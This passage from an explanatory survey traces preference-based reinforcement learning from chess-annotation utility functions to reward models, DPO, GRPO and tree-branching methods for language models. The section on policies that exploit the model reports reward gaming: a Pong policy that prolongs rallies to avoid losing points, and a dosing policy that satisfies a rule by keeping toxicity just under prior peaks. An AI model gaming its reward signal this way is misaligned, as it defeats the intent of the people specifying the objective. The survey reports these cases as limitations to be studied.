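Utility functions differ in what they score. A value-based function scores a state by how well things are likely to go from there. A return-based function scores a whole trajectory. A reward-based function, or reward model, scores each step, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. Wirth and Fürnkranz began with a value-based function for chess.

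### Learning from chess annotations

Chess annotations were one of the original motivations for a learner that could use qualitative judgements. Commentators have symbols for positions and six symbols for moves, which range from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good). If a commentator marks one reply "?" and another "??", the first is better than the second in that position. A label ranker can learn from this kind of preference.

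Wirth notes that choosing a chess move can be treated as label ranking, but he and Fürnkranz instead turned each preference between two moves into a preference between the resulting positions. They could do this because every chess move leads to exactly one position. The conversion let them combine move and position annotations in one training set.

A label ranker that trains one classifier per pair of moves would also have been impractical. There are about 1,800 possible moves of a piece from one square to another, so it would have needed about 1.6 million classifiers, and the database supplied only 190,000 move preferences. A chess program also looks several moves ahead and compares positions at the ends of different lines. A utility function can be used to compare these positions, but ranking the moves within each position doesn't show which position is better.

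The data came from a commercial database of more than five million games, of which 86,767 had annotations. The annotated games produced 5.05 million position preferences as well as the move preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared annotations only within the same game, because one commentator may call an advantage decisive that another calls moderate.

They described each position s by a list of features φ(s), such as the difference in material and the safety of the king, and gave it the utility

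U(s) = θ · φ(s)

which is a weighted sum of the features. A support vector machine chose the weights θ. For each preference for s over s′, it tried to make U(s) at least one point higher than U(s′), and it paid a penalty for any shortfall. The researchers then put the weights into Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program, in place of its hand-made ones. One version had 16 features and another had 650.

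#### Playing strength

In the first tournaments, the programs learned only from move preferences and reached Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, of roughly 2,520 to 2,640. A version with random weights reached 2,332, so the annotations contained useful information. The original Cuckoo reached 2,966, a lead of more than 300 points, which means winning about 85% of the points.

Position preferences worked much better than move preferences, and adding move preferences to them brought no further gain. More data hardly helped either. A possible reason is that the difference in material had only 13% of the importance in the learned weights that it had in Cuckoo's own, while threats against pieces had 284%.

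Wirth's explanation is that commentators annotate interesting positions. They don't bother to write that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing. When they do discuss a missing queen, the player has often sacrificed it for a good reason. The program was therefore trained on many examples in which material seemed to matter little.

To correct this, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions that a commentator had already called lost and removed another piece from the losing side, which had to make the position worse. These artificial examples raised the importance of material from 13% to 34% of its original value and made the program with 16 features clearly stronger. With 650 features, the results were less stable.

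According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, the learned function could approach the performance of the hand-made one, but the best results took 2.12 million preferences and a short list of ready-made features.

#### Wrong and contradictory annotations

Wirth concludes that noise is the most substantial problem with human preferences. Commentators make mistakes and contradict each other, and the support vector machine is sensitive to this. If d is the utility of the preferred position minus that of the other, its penalty is

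max(0, 1 − d)

A mistaken annotation with d = −9 adds 10 to the loss, as much as ten preferences with d = 0 combined. Training may therefore distort the weights to fit one bad annotation. Wirth's remedy is a sigmoid loss, which levels off. With 1/(1 + e^d), for example, no annotation can add more than 1.

Two difficulties that PBPI faced did not arise in chess. Commentators judge a position by its long-term prospects, so they perform the temporal credit assignment themselves. The rules of chess are also known, so a program can compute where each move leads. In most other tasks, a learner has to find out from experience what its actions do.

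### From comparisons to a reward function

*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) addresses the general case. Its algorithm learns a reward-based utility function and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning method that needs no model of the environment.

Suppose a pendulum controller should keep the pendulum upright without pushing too much. An upright step is worth one point and each push costs c points, but nobody knows c. A user compares two pairs of runs:

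| Preferred run | Other run | What the preference implies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 upright steps, 40 pushes | 30 upright steps, 10 pushes | 50 − 40c > 30 − 10c, so c < 0.67 |
| 40 upright steps, 10 pushes | 45 upright steps, 30 pushes | 40 − 10c > 45 − 30c, so c > 0.25 |

The user has never assigned a number to a push, but two comparisons show that the penalty for one is between 0.25 and 0.67 upright steps. The program can now score runs the user has never seen. This works only if the user's judgement is a sum over steps.

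Any c in this range fits the preferences, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest version adds up the differences in utility between the preferred run and the other run in each comparison, counting negative differences double, and picks the weights that maximize the total. Here it would choose c = 0.25, at the edge of the range, because a smaller penalty for pushing widens the gap in the first comparison. The runs in the second comparison would then tie. To avoid such trade-offs, the researchers also tried a Bayesian version in which satisfying another preference always counts for more than widening a gap.

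The whole algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the utility function to all the preferences so far.
2. Use it to give every recorded step a new reward, estimate a Q-function from these rewards, and improve the policy without letting it change too much at once.
3. Run the new policy ten times.
4. Take the run with the highest predicted utility and ask for a comparison with the best run so far.

Unlike PBPI, this algorithm keeps its preferences and recorded runs from round to round, and step 2 updates the old runs whenever the utility function changes.

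The experiments used one comparison per round plus one at the start, so 15 rounds on the acrobot took 16 comparisons. The median score there, which penalizes the number of steps needed, was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC in the same set-up. The bicycle task took 25 rounds, and swinging up a pendulum took 40. The simple version did well on every task and fitted the weights in less than a tenth of a second, while the Bayesian version took 80 to 150 seconds.

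These numbers are very small, but a program supplied the preferences by comparing the true rewards, and it made no mistakes. The researchers also ensured that every acrobot run produced a usable preference within the first three rounds, because a random policy seldom swings the arm up. The comparison with EPMC doesn't isolate the effect of the utility function, because EPMC looks up its values in a table, while the newer method generalises between similar states.

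### Short clips and neural networks

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the same idea to much harder tasks. Their reward model was a neural network, so nobody had to design features for it. People compared video clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and learns from the rewards that the model predicts.
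2. The program selects pairs of clips from these runs and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls them equally good or says they cannot be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

To train the model, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and apply the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

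Here R_1 and R_2 are the two sums. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so a surprising answer changes the network more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

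"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward models on different samples of the data and showed raters the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but often below learning from the true reward |
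| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving alongside other cars | About 1,300 | Stayed level with them for much of the time |

The last three tasks are the clearest examples of the method's purpose because they had no reward function. The other tasks had one, so the method's performance on them can be compared with training on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback produced better results than the same learning algorithm with the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the program failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

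#### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who had learned reward functions from comparisons in 2012 and 2014, and that their method of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They did not present their work as an answer to PBPI. They cite the 2012 PBPI paper once, among "other lines of research", without discussing its weaknesses, and they list the 2016 paper among earlier work on human ratings and rankings.

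The approach soon became standard. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses the same reward model and formula. By then, few people would have associated the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" with ranking actions.

### Comparisons that stay useful

Wirth says he turned to utility functions because EPMC had no feedback on most of the steps in a run and could learn about a new run only by asking the expert again. A utility function can score both those steps and new runs without further queries.

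A label ranker also generalises to new states, but its action preferences hold only for the policy that the rollouts followed. A preference for being upright over having fallen holds under every policy, so a reward model can still use first-round comparisons in the hundredth round.

The difference matters most when people supply the judgements. The chemotherapy experiment, with 1,000 simulated patients, made 60,000 comparisons per round. Christiano and colleagues report that people took three to five seconds to compare two clips. At that speed, one round would take between 50 and 83 hours, and PBPI would then need new comparisons for the next round. Their 700 comparisons for a robotics task took about an hour or less.

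A reward model still needs new comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the results were poor because the improved policy reached situations the model hadn't been trained on. But with a reward model, new comparisons add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Being able to reuse comparisons is the best-supported explanation for the shift, since it is Wirth's stated motive and the experimental results are consistent with it.

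### Clips that start in different states

PBPI has to reset its simulator to the same state for both actions. Christiano and colleagues, who mention this requirement in connection with Wilson and colleagues, could not assume that a program can start from any state, so their clips generally begin in different states.

PBPI could wrongly credit the first action in such clips for an easier starting state. A reward model avoids this problem. If a person prefers a clip in which the robot is already standing to one in which it is lying down, the model learns to assign a higher reward to standing, without having to identify which actions make the robot stand up. The reinforcement learning algorithm later finds those actions through trial and error.

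Wirth writes in his thesis that he knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, and the survey by Wirth and colleagues lists this as an important open problem. Both works also discuss the 2017 method, which learned from preferences between clips with different starting states.

Still, resets explain only part of the shift. EPMC needed only to repeat runs from the same starting state, but it did not catch on either. Many utility-based methods were just as demanding. Six of the eleven entries in Wirth's table require a known model of the environment, and others need a suitable policy with few parameters or a large set of recorded data. Only two methods, from 2016 and 2017, are listed without any such requirement. A utility function makes it possible to learn without a simulator, but most of the early methods didn't take advantage of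 this.

### Rewards that existing algorithms can use

Once a program has a reward for every step, it can use the Bellman equation to compute each state's value from the value of the next state, without a full rollout from every state. Suppose a robot gets one point for reaching a charging station and nothing for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state one step from the station is worth 1, the state before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. PBPI has no such values to pass back, so it has to run a new set of rollouts from each sample state.

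The researchers who developed PBPI knew that they had no preference-based counterpart to this equation. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues say that one way preference-based learning differs from ordinary reinforcement learning is that it cannot pass numerical feedback between states. They recommend reward-based utilities because these allow the use of efficient existing methods. None of these researchers says that the missing equation caused others to abandon PBPI, so that is a plausible inference.

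Learned utility functions also let researchers use the powerful algorithms that existed by 2017 for training neural networks with numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues used one for the robots and another for the Atari games, and they could have used others. Once they have predicted rewards, they write, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem". Researchers who ranked actions instead would have had to build and tune a new algorithm for tasks of this size.

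This practical advantage doesn't prove that rankings are worse to learn. Nobody tried PBPI with a large neural network on these tasks. The chemotherapy comparison by Xu and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because PBPI and the learned reward used different policy learners. Later methods for language models train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so numerical rewards are not the only way to train a large network from preferences.

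PBPI's need for a fixed list of actions was a clearer obstacle in robotics. A robot with several joints must set a continuous force at each one. Even with only five force levels for each of six joints, there would be 15,625 combined actions and about 122 million pairs of actions. The 2016 algorithm and the one Christiano and colleagues used for their robots handle continuous actions directly. But the need for continuous actions can't explain the choice of a reward model for Atari games, where the player has at most 18 actions, about as many as in the largest pendulum experiment.

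### What a single scale leaves out

A utility function puts all outcomes in one order, but Fürnkranz and colleagues designed their 2012 framework for cases where no such order exists. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips cannot be compared, but they leave those pairs out of the training data, and the reward model still gives both clips a number.

The courier robot's owner, for example, cannot choose between "on time but damaged" and "late but intact". A reward model trained on the other comparisons will give both outcomes middling scores. One will probably score slightly higher for reasons unrelated to the owner's preferences, such as the network's random starting weights. If the robot can achieve only these two outcomes, it will pursue whichever scored higher.

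PBPI only partly avoids this difficulty. It also drops incomparable pairs, and its label ranker still returns a complete order of the actions in each state. However, PBPI orders actions separately in each state, while a utility function applies the same trade-off everywhere.

According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, no utility-based method of the time could offer the user a set of policies with different trade-offs. They suggest learning several utilities at once, such as one for punctuality and one for damage, and leaving the choice between them open. Zhong and Wang's 2026 treatment method takes the weights from each patient's answers, but it still assumes that every patient has some rate at which they would trade one outcome for another.

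Cyclic preferences cause a different error. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 5/9 of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance in every comparison, however much data it is fitted to. The 2026 method of Colaço Carr and colleagues can represent such cycles, but it requires the strength of each preference between single steps, which is more information than a person provides by choosing between two clips.

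#### Judgements that do not add up

Using a reward model also means assuming that the value of a rollout is the sum of the values of its steps. A passenger may tolerate one sharp turn but feel sick after the fifth. A penalty for each turn can't capture this unless the state includes the number of turns so far. Wirth warns that the assumption fails easily when the expert knows something about the situation that the program's state description omits. PBPI compares whole rollouts, so it can use the passenger's judgement directly, but its policy would still need the number of turns to act on that judgement properly.

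The Bradley-Terry formula for human choices can be wrong too. *B-Pref* points out that a reward model may misread people's preferences if it ignores how their answers deviate from the formula. For example, someone who always prefers the clip with the faster robot will teach the model that speed is valuable, even if safety matters more to them.

#### Policies that exploit the model

Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which makes it good at finding behaviour that the reward model overrates. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for the table-tennis game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training. The model captured only part of what makes a good game. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

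When a policy learns to exploit predicted rewards, new comparisons can correct the problem because they show people what the policy has learned to do. PBPI makes this correction in every round, since it judges the current policy's actual results and has no predicted rewards to exploit. However, this requires many comparisons, which made PBPI impractical for human judges.

Replacing the judges with a fixed rule reintroduces the risk. The chemotherapy rule ignored how long toxicity lasted, so a policy could satisfy it by keeping toxicity just below each patient's previous peak for months, and PBPI would rank doses accordingly.

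## Comparing continuations from the same point in language models

PBPI needs a simulator that can start in any state, a short list of actions and a very large number of comparisons. With language models, the programs behind chatbots, the first requirement is easy to meet, and often the third is too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Researchers often treat a whole reasoning step as one action instead.

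To return to an earlier state, a program only has to give the model the same text again. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out that such resets are rare elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where the standard software library, Gym, returns only to the initial state. Adding a given step to a text also always produces the same new text, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the model's own choices. But restoring the text doesn't undo actions the model took outside it, such as buying a train ticket.

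Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled several continuations from each step of an answer to a maths problem and averaged their results. They did this because the usual value network, a second model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out, was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. Their method matched the best results of the alternatives up to three times faster. It resembles API more than PBPI because it averages numerical results.

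### Direct preference optimisation

Training on preferences usually required a separate reward model until Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without one. They start from the usual goal, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this training. For a reward function r, the best policy is

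π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and β controls how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss for that pair is

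loss = −log σ( β · [log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Before training, the policy equals the reference model and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the strongest effect on it. In a test on summaries, human raters preferred DPO's version to that of a policy trained with a reward model 58% of the time.

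DPO doesn't need a ranker either, because the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, already rank the answers. But every answer still has an implicit score, so DPO, like the reward model, can't represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Preferred and rejected steps

A preference between two whole answers doesn't show which step made the difference. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, therefore compare single steps that follow the same text. They used Mistral-7B, an open model, after training it on about 540,000 maths and coding problems. One round goes like this:

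1. Take a question and the beginning of an answer, and sample several possible next steps from the current model.
2. Continue from these steps until the answers are complete. A tree search decides which steps get more continuations.
3. Score a finished answer 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Add the model's own estimate, between 0 and 1, that the reasoning is right.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree to give each step a Q-value.
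5. At each depth of the tree, choose one beginning. The next step with the highest Q-value becomes the preferred step, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected step.
6. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeat with the updated model.

Suppose a model is asked for the price of three shirts at 20 euros each with a 10% discount, and its answer so far is "The shirts cost 60 euros." One sampled next step subtracts 10%, and another subtracts 10 euros. Most continuations of the first step end at the correct price, 54 euros, and most continuations of the second end at 50, so the first step is preferred. The comparison does not rate the opening sentence, because both steps follow it.

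Xie and colleagues keep doubtful pairs, which PBPI discards, but soften their labels according to how often the search visited each step. If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the rejected one 10 times, training treats the label as 75% certain.

They also tested two variants, one that compared whole answers and one that collected all its pairs from the starting model. These are the percentages of correct answers on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), science exams (ARC-Challenge) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA):

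| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Steps, pairs from the starting model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Whole answers, new pairs each round | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Steps, new pairs each round | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

CommonsenseQA was the only benchmark where comparing steps was much better than comparing whole answers. On MATH it was slightly worse, and the quality of the judgements mattered more. When the search could also use reference solutions, the accuracy of the training signals rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the MATH score rose to 34.7%. Without an example answer, the model's estimates of its own reasoning on MATH were no better than chance.

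### The parts of PBPI in this method

| Part | PBPI | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Sample states chosen in advance | Beginnings of answers that the search reaches |
| Actions | A fixed list | A few next steps sampled from the model |
| Rollouts | The same number for each action | More for promising steps |
| Comparison | A significance test for each pair | Highest Q-value against lowest |
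| Policy update | A new label ranker | The same model, adjusted with DPO |

In both methods, the updated policy produces the next round's rollouts. Xie and colleagues prove that training on a fixed set of pairs can fail if the set never includes a bad answer that the current policy is now likely to produce. With their method, accuracy still rose and fell from round to round, much as PBPI can make a policy worse.

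The biggest difference is the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, LPC would need about 450 million classifiers just to compare single tokens. A language model can use token probabilities to compute the probability of any step, including steps that appear in no rollout. However, a comparison covers only the steps that the model sampled. If all of them are poor, training still favours the least bad one.

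The judgements also come from a different source, a program that can check a maths answer against the known solution, so thousands of comparisons need only computing time. PBPI was meant for outcomes that people can compare but not score, whereas Xie and colleagues first compute Q-values and then keep little more than their order, as PBPI did on the pendulum.

These methods resemble PBPI, but there is no evidence that they derive directly from it. Xie and colleagues name AlphaZero, the game-playing program, as their inspiration and cite none of the PBPI or EPMC papers of 2011 to 2013. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2014 paper that Cheng and Hüllermeier co-wrote, but its method races whole policies against each other.

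### Scoring a group of answers

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) keeps the numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a way to train without a value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program or a reward model gives each answer i a reward r_i. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the answer's *advantage* as

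A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give advantages of about 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. Comparing only the best and worst answers would leave out the second, and ranking all three wouldn't show that the second is nearly as good as the first. A correct answer also gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct. In a group of eight, its advantage is 2.65 if it is the only correct answer and 0.38 if seven are correct.

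With only two answers, this extra information disappears. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference in reward, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same advantages, 1 and −1, as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. Larger groups also amount to a set of comparisons if the only rewards are "right" and "wrong". *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO in that case as a contrast between every correct answer and every incorrect one, so two correct and six incorrect answers make 12 pairs.

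A group of answers provides no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of a correct answer and G is the group size. For a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, this probability is 82% with two answers and 43% with eight. Sampling eight answers before choosing a pair can reduce the same problem in DPO.

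Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers, using DPO, with training it on groups of answers, using GRPO. For maths, each DPO pair contained a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. On 500 test problems, the model scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after DPO with answers from the starting model. GRPO and DPO with answers generated during training both reached just over 58%, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

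On open-ended requests, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on only the best and the worst. With one language model as the judge, DPO won 83.1% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval test, and GRPO won 75.2% of its own. On a second test, Arena-Hard, which method did better depended on the judge. GRPO's use of all the scores in the group therefore brought no consistent gain.

Using answers from a recent version of the model mattered more than the choice between pairs and scores, but the answers didn't have to come from the latest version. In the maths experiment, DPO did just as well when the model that wrote the answers was updated only once every 100 training steps. PBPI may likewise not have needed to discard all its comparisons after each round.

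### Branching in the middle of an answer

GRPO compares rollouts from a shared state, the prompt, but gives every token in an answer the same credit. Many newer methods branch partway through an answer. *SIPO* (2026) lists five earlier papers, four of them from 2026, that compare continuations of a shared beginning.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions with a search engine. In its method, Tree-GRPO, a model might write two complete answers and then restart each from two random steps. This gives six answers for about the work of four, because a restart saves half the work on average. The method computes each answer's advantage within its own tree (an original answer and its restarts) and again across all the trees, then adds the two.

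They tested Qwen2.5-3B on questions that require several searches. With a budget of about four complete answers per question, the average scores were:

| Training | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO with separate answers | 31.8% |
| Branching, advantages across trees only | 33.8% |
| Branching, both kinds of advantage | 36.8% |
| Branching, advantages within trees only | Training collapsed |

Branching helped partly because it produced more answers on the same budget, which explains the result in the second row. Comparing answers within a tree added another three points, but with only three answers per tree, this comparison was too noisy to work alone. With seven per tree, it worked alone, scoring 34.6%, against 31.4% for separate answers on the same budget. With the smaller budget, the benefit was 1.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

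Ji and colleagues also prove that if every continuation either wins or loses, the within-tree update pushes the model in the same direction as direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of steps. The two methods differ only in how they weight each pair.

Tree-GRPO restarts at random steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether the choice of step matters. They took a failed answer and restarted it either at a random step or just before the first mistake, which the model had to find. For each question, the model generated four answers from the beginning and four from the restart point. They gave ordinary GRPO about the same amount of computation.

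Random restarts did about as well as GRPO. Restarts before the suspected mistake gave the best result on seven of ten tests for Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten for OLMo-3-7B. On StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, the Qwen model scored 69.5% with GRPO, 69.6% with random restarts and 74.9% with restarts before the suspected mistake. But on olympiad problems like those in its training, it scored 25.5%, compared with 26.0% before any training.

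The model often misjudged where the mistake was. On coding tasks, about half of its restarts came too late and kept the error in the shared text, according to a stronger model that checked them. In those cases, four new attempts produced a correct solution 16.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% when the shared text was sound.

These results suggest a weakness in PBPI, which chose its sample states without regard to where the policy was going wrong. In the analysis by Samanta and colleagues, if only a tenth of visited states leave much room for improvement, knowing exactly which ones cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100. They trace their approach to Conservative Policy Iteration, an algorithm from 2002 that also runs rollouts from sampled states. Their method still needs answers that a program can check.

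Two papers from October 2026 describe problems that better restarts don't solve. *PTGPO* (2026) warns that a final result can mix the effect of one step with those of later decisions, so a good step may lose the comparison because of a later mistake. More rollouts per step, as in PBPI, would average out such mistakes, but they take a lot of compute when each one is a long text. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that comparing sampled steps only with each other removes whatever value they share. If all of them are better than what the model usually writes, the comparison can't make all of them more likely.
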